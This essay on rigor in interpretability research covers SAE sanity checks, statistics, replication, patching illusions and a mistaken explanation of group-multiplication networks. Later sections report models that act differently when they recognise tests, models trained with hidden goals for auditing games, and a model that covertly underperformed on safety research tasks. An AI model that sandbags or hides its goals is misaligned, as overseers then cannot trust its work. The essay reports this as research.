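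Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE's encoder computes how active each unit is, and its decoder gives each unit a direction in the model's activations. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest normally. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

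The milder version nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with single units, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. But its directions were not very random by the end, since the limit allowed each one to turn by about 37 degrees. With the decoder completely frozen, the editing score fell to 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was also much worse. So learning the directions matters, though some of the standard scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

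Jørgensen and Hansen also ablated their own method. They removed the step that kept only units with a strong estimated effect on the model's output. This made only a modest difference, and the selected units still steered better than random ones. Most of the method's benefit therefore seems to come from matching units to labelled posts.

### Statistics and selection

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Many fields accept anything below .05. *Highly Opinionated Advice* tells researchers to doubt exploratory results unless p < .001, because they could have tried so many hypotheses. Someone who checks 1,000 SAE units for a link with lying should expect 50 to pass at .05 by luck, and one at .001. With 16,000 units, about 16 would pass even the stricter test by luck, so any units that pass would need retesting on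 new data.

Nanda supports this with figures from psychology. In 103 attempted replications, 74% of the findings originally reported at p ≤ .005 held up, compared with 28% of those between .005 and .05. A rough model shows why the gap is so large. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect at the .05 level 80% of the time, about 50 true effects will reach .005, along with four or five false ones. Another 30 true effects will land between .005 and .05, along with about 40 false ones. A result in this upper band is therefore more likely to be false than true, even though it counts as significant. The rates for interpretability could well be different.

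The invented probe beat the word-count classifier by three percentage points on 1,000 statements. Suppose only the probe was right on 90 of them and only the classifier on 60. The p-value is then about .02, which is too weak to base a paper on. With twice as many statements and the same proportions, it would fall below .001. But even a very small p-value doesn't rule out confounds. The probe's comparison with guessing already had a minuscule p-value, and vocabulary could explain nearly all of that result.

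Hand-picked examples can mislead as badly as a lenient threshold. Korznikov and colleagues found convincing units among the best-scoring ones in their partly random SAEs, including a unit for future events and deadlines. But when the encoder was random, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7. Readers shown only the best units wouldn't know this, which is why Nanda asks authors to show randomly chosen examples. Smith and colleagues point out that sampling all units equally can still make an SAE seem more interpretable than it is if its most active units are hard to interpret, and they tried giving more weight to units that are active more often.

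Authors should also record which predictions they made before seeing the data. In the probe example, the researcher might have written down that a truth detector should score at least 80% on new topics. Without that note, the researcher could easily present 62% as the partial transfer they had expected. A prediction made in advance is better evidence, but Nanda cautions that it can come true for the wrong reason, as one of his own did.

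### Bugs and re-implementation

Running faulty code again usually produces the same wrong answer, so Nanda rebuilds critical experiments in a different way. For the probe, the researcher could extract the activations with another library and replace the trained classifier with the difference between the average activations on true and false statements. If that direction scores far below 91%, the cause may be a bug or a real difference between the methods.

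It also helps to reproduce a published number before trying to improve on it. Jørgensen and Hansen re-ran the benchmark's SAE and prompting baselines, and their SAE scores were close to the published ones. Without this check, a reader couldn't have told whether their higher scores came from better units or from a difference in measurement.

Datasets can also contain wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a classifier kept disagreeing with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and that many of the sentences it marked as ungrammatical really were. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. Some of those differences may be the language models' mistakes, since human judges had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

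Nanda's advice to check at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning makes most sense when the unchecked ones are the least important. If a paper has eight experiments, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious bug, there is a 34% chance that at least one has one. If perfect checks clear six of them, the chance falls to 10%. Real checks miss some bugs, so the improvement would be smaller.

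### A checklist for reading someone else's paper

The right tests depend on what the authors claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat selected examples as weak evidence for what a unit means, and a correlation in the training data as weak evidence that a probe can predict anything. For a claim about how the model works, they want the intervention to have the predicted effect, and stronger evidence includes tests of other pathways. A reader can check the following:

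- **Claim:** Do the authors say that information is present, that the model uses it, or that their method is better than others?
- **Confounds:** How well does a classifier do with only the words, the length or the formatting?
- **Controls:** Does the effect disappear in a random network, with shuffled labels, or after random changes of equal size?
- **New data:** Does the result hold on topics or prompts unlike those in the training set?
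- **Baselines:** Did the strongest simple method get the same information and as much tuning?
- **Ablations:** Does the method still work when something random replaces the part that is supposed to explain its success?
- **Selection:** How many layers, units and settings did the authors try, and did they choose among them without looking at the test data?
- **Examples:** Did they pick the examples at random, and which predictions did they make in advance?
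- **Bugs:** Did anyone obtain the main result with separate code or by another route?

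## Errors that authors' own checks miss

A paper can do well on nearly every item on that checklist and still give the wrong explanation. This happened to Nanda with a prediction he made before seeing the main evidence.

### A prediction that came true for the wrong reason

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. Their main example was the group of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives the two and has to name the single one.

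Nanda had worked out an algorithm for this, based on an idea of Sam Marks's, and felt very confident that the network would use it. The algorithm turns each shuffle into a 4×4 matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. For shuffles *a* and *b*, the score of answer *c* is

score(*c*) = tr(*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*)*ρ*(*c*)⁻¹)

where *ρ* gives a shuffle's matrix and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer scores 4, and every other answer scores less.

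The evidence looked excellent. Two patterns, this score and a simpler one for whether a shuffle is odd or even, explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. The input weights used almost exactly the 17 dimensions the algorithm needed, out of a possible 120. The researchers could extract the product matrix from the hidden neurons with hardly any error. When they deleted it, the network's loss (a measure of its error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 it would get by guessing. Deleting the parts the algorithm didn't need did not hurt the network's performance. Networks trained on six other groups gave similar results.

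Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network never multiplies matrices, and each neuron tests a much simpler condition, such as whether the combined shuffle takes card 1 to position 5. This is true exactly when the first shuffle puts card 1 in the position that the second shuffle moves to position 5. A neuron can compare these two positions by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so that the total is zero only if the positions match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of card and position, are enough to identify any shuffle. The 24 shuffles that take card 1 to position 5 form a coset, a block of related elements in a group.

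The 2023 tests couldn't distinguish these accounts because the trace in Nanda's formula equals the number of cards that *c* and the right answer put in the same position, minus one. The right answer matches on all five cards and scores 4, while an answer with two cards swapped matches on three and scores 2. A network that counts matching cards therefore ranks the answers exactly as one that multiplies matrices would. Extracting the matrix doesn't distinguish the accounts either, since anyone who knows where each card goes can write the matrix down. Deleting the matrix also deletes the card positions. A network that tracked cards would have passed nearly all of the tests, even though they looked like several different lines of evidence. Stander and colleagues report that they couldn't replicate the results of the remaining tests.

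If a neuron only tracks positions, as the researchers propose, its input from each shuffle should take only a few values across all 120 shuffles. The matrix account doesn't predict this pattern, but the researchers found it in the vast majority of neurons in 228 networks. A neuron in these networks outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so its output is the same for some mismatches as for a match. When the researchers made the neurons output the absolute value of the total instead, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell.

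Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier papers had described single neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. They proposed that each neuron uses a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange, such as five evenly spaced points for the five cards. They turned explanations into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A better explanation should allow a higher guarantee with less computation. On 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed 0% every time. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but guaranteed 0% for roughly half. Many of the networks in that half turned out not to match the explanation.

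A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may be based on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account can't hold, and the effects were in the same direction as before. So the follow-up's causal tests had a weakness similar to the original's.

The 2023 paper did contain a clue, because the networks learned one of the two 4×4 versions of the shuffles far more often than the other. Chughtai and colleagues reported this as a puzzle, since they had expected which one a network learned to be arbitrary. According to Wu and colleagues, the common version needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. Nanda now tells researchers to look for such anomalies before they settle on a hypothesis.

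In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda accepts that a different explanation was correct. Other researchers continue to use both explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) builds on cosets, while *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on the matrix algorithm. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that each neuron in a simplified network settles on a single matrix version of the group. The proof supports an observation common to all three accounts but does not establish how the neurons combine.

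### A patch that creates what it seems to find

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how activation patching can mislead. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher copies part of the activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that part seems to store the landmark's location.

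Researchers often want to copy a single direction rather than a whole component. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the amounts of it in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum runs, the patched activations are

*h*′ = *h*ᵦ + (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)*v*

This changes the answer only if *v* differs between the two prompts and the rest of the model responds to it. But these two properties can come from different directions.

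A hypothetical component has just two numbers. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for both landmarks, but raising it to 1 would make the model output "Paris". The model's answer comes from elsewhere.

| What the researcher copies into the Colosseum run | Patched component | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | Rome |
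| The first number | (1, 0) | Rome |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | Rome |
| The whole component | (1, 0) | Rome |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Paris |

Along the diagonal, the two prompts differ by √2, so the patch adds 1 to both numbers. The difference in the first number therefore changes the second, which the model normally leaves at 0. A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that it stores the location. Copying the whole component as a control would cast doubt on that conclusion, because copying it changes nothing.

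Researchers can find such a direction without bad luck, because some methods search for whichever direction changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues think the risk is greatest inside a model's blocks of neurons, where many directions have no effect on later layers. In one experiment, the task was to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but earlier work had found that the block it was in contributed almost nothing to the task. The researchers also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did encode the order, and confirmed it with experiments on how the model used it.

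Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions, but they thought the examples had moved the field forward.

The toy component shows why the two sides can disagree about the same results. It can also be described by the sum and the difference of its two numbers. The sum and the difference each distinguish the landmarks and affect the answer, but their effects cancel. Patching the diagonal changes only the sum, so the effects no longer cancel. On this description, the sum carries information that affects the model's answer, so calling it an illusion seems harsh. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find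 it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Repeating the patch can't show which description is right, because both predict the same result.

### The missing scoreboard

One interpretability researcher thinks such mistakes arise because the field has no benchmark for how well someone has understood a network. People who build more capable models have public benchmarks, so a bad idea soon shows up as a low score. Researchers who bring the loose habits that those benchmarks make safe into interpretability have no such check on their mistakes.

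In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They removed parts to see what stopped working, checked which conditions made each part active, and summarised the activity of many parts in a few dimensions. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip works. Anyone can check this against the chip's design, but nobody has such a design for a trained language model.

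A reader who had helped create InterpBench, a set of networks with known mechanisms, suggested testing interpretability methods on such networks. The researcher agreed that this was valuable, but said that you can't be sure a realistically trained network learned the algorithm you expected, and that if you force it to learn a particular one, both the training and the algorithm may be unrealistic. The first problem arose with the shuffling networks, where the researchers understood the task completely but still disagreed about what the networks had learned.

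### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nanda's team proposed a partial remedy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team starts with a goal that matters for future AI systems, then chooses a task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. The team first tries methods that take little effort, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops a new method only if these fail.

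The team had learned this from its work on SAEs. For the first half of 2024 it mostly tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately while using few units. But nobody knew how accurate the reconstructions needed to be, and the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs would be useful. It learned much more by testing them on tasks, where simple probes often did better.

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team points out that the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The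 team doubts that this happened here, but says it is important to check.

If the aim is to understand something, the task can be a prediction that could fail. The team wants predictions about behaviour, such as "steering with this vector will increase blackmail", because a claim that some SAE unit represents test awareness is more open to interpretation. Yet the matrix account of the shuffling networks correctly predicted what would happen when researchers deleted parts, and the account was still mistaken. To expose the mistake, the researchers would have needed a prediction on which the rival accounts differed, such as the effect of switching the neurons to absolute values.

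A technique can also be useful when the explanation behind it is false. Researchers can edit a fact in a language model by making a small change to its weights, even in places where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues explain that the edit can activate an unused route, much as the diagonal patch did, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

In an earlier online exchange, a critic told Nanda that researchers who chase measurable tasks might learn to adjust models and draw clear pictures of them while missing much of what happens inside them. The critic wanted researchers to aim directly for true knowledge. Nanda replied that the danger came from training AI systems on measurable targets, and that he used tasks only to find out which research ideas worked. The critic answered that choosing which research to continue is also a form of optimisation.

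By December 2025 the team had accepted much of that worry. It warned that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching statements like "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception, so it told researchers to keep asking how a task might diverge from the real goal, and to replace the task if it did. In his talk that month, Nanda said that objective tasks help researchers find things that are true, but that true findings aren't necessarily useful, so he wants tasks that lead to findings that are both. This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but the fact-editing case shows that a method's success doesn't prove the explanation behind it.

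One task he cites comes close to testing understanding directly. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to discover it. Because the first group knows the goal, it can tell when a plausible answer is wrong. But the second group was given a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. According to Google DeepMind, some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search through the text, which might not work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident. A version without the documents would be a better test of methods that look inside the model.

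### Checks by other people

A mentor is normally the first outsider to look for flaws, but Nanda, who supervised the shuffling project, had proposed its hypothesis and developed the full algorithm himself. A new team, Stander and colleagues, noticed that the neurons' inputs fell into a few distinct values, which the first team had missed. They say they then needed extensive effort to understand why their conclusions differed from the first team's. They thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]."

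Peer review didn't resolve the conflict. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the first paper in 2023 and the second in 2024. Reviewers mostly judge the evidence a paper presents. The first paper included ablations, several kinds of measurement and results on seven groups, and little in it would have given a reviewer reason to plot the neurons' inputs.

Reviewers' tastes also discourage the kind of work that found the error. In *Highly Opinionated Advice*, Nanda complains that the demand for novelty favours ambitious, shaky claims over simple, rigorous ones. Once someone has published a shaky case for a claim, making a rigorous one can seem less exciting, even though it may be worth more. Nanda counts careful replications and negative results as novel because they change what people should believe, but he thinks many reviewers disagree. He is free to do the science first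 and worry about reviewers at the end, but he admits that people with careers to build may not be.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) with the conflict over the shuffling networks. They worry that hospitals and other users in high-stakes fields can't tell which interpretability claims to trust. They propose a public platform where people can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time. Experts would turn the practices that prove useful into guidelines for auditors, and another system would record the evidence and assumptions each claim depends on.

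Their sample guidelines include testing on random models, reporting failures and confirming correlations with interventions. The 2023 paper had already done much of this, so a guideline requiring interventions would not, by itself, have caught its error. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The record of dependencies looks more promising for this kind of case. It wouldn't have found the mistake either, but once someone else had, it could have alerted everyone building on the matrix algorithm.

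### When AI agents run the experiments

In September 2025, Nanda advised researchers to rewrite key AI-written experiments by hand and expressed doubts about models as critics. Three months later, Google DeepMind counted it among the field's successes that some investigations had become systematic enough for agents to carry out. Agents could make replication much less work, which matters because journals and conferences reward it so little. They also make it easy to run far more experiments than anyone can rewrite by hand.

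An agent can introduce a new kind of confound by working harder on some tasks than on others. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. If an agent implements both a new method and the baseline but puts less work into the baseline, the new method will look better even if the code has no bugs. A failed experiment is also hard to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the agent may not have tried very hard.

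Nanda's advice to rewrite the key experiments therefore still makes sense, even with agents that write excellent code. For the rest, researchers can test agents on tasks with known answers, for example by asking an agent to reproduce a result they have already confirmed, or by planting ten bugs in a project and counting how many a reviewing agent finds. They can also describe the new method and the baseline in neutral terms, so that the agent doesn't know which one they hope will perform better.

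Testing models on planted bugs would give some indication of whether Nanda was right to doubt them as critics, but an agent that finds eight of ten planted bugs may do worse on mistakes nobody thought to plant. Using a second copy of the same model as a reviewer adds less protection than it seems to, because both copies may overlook the same alternative explanation.
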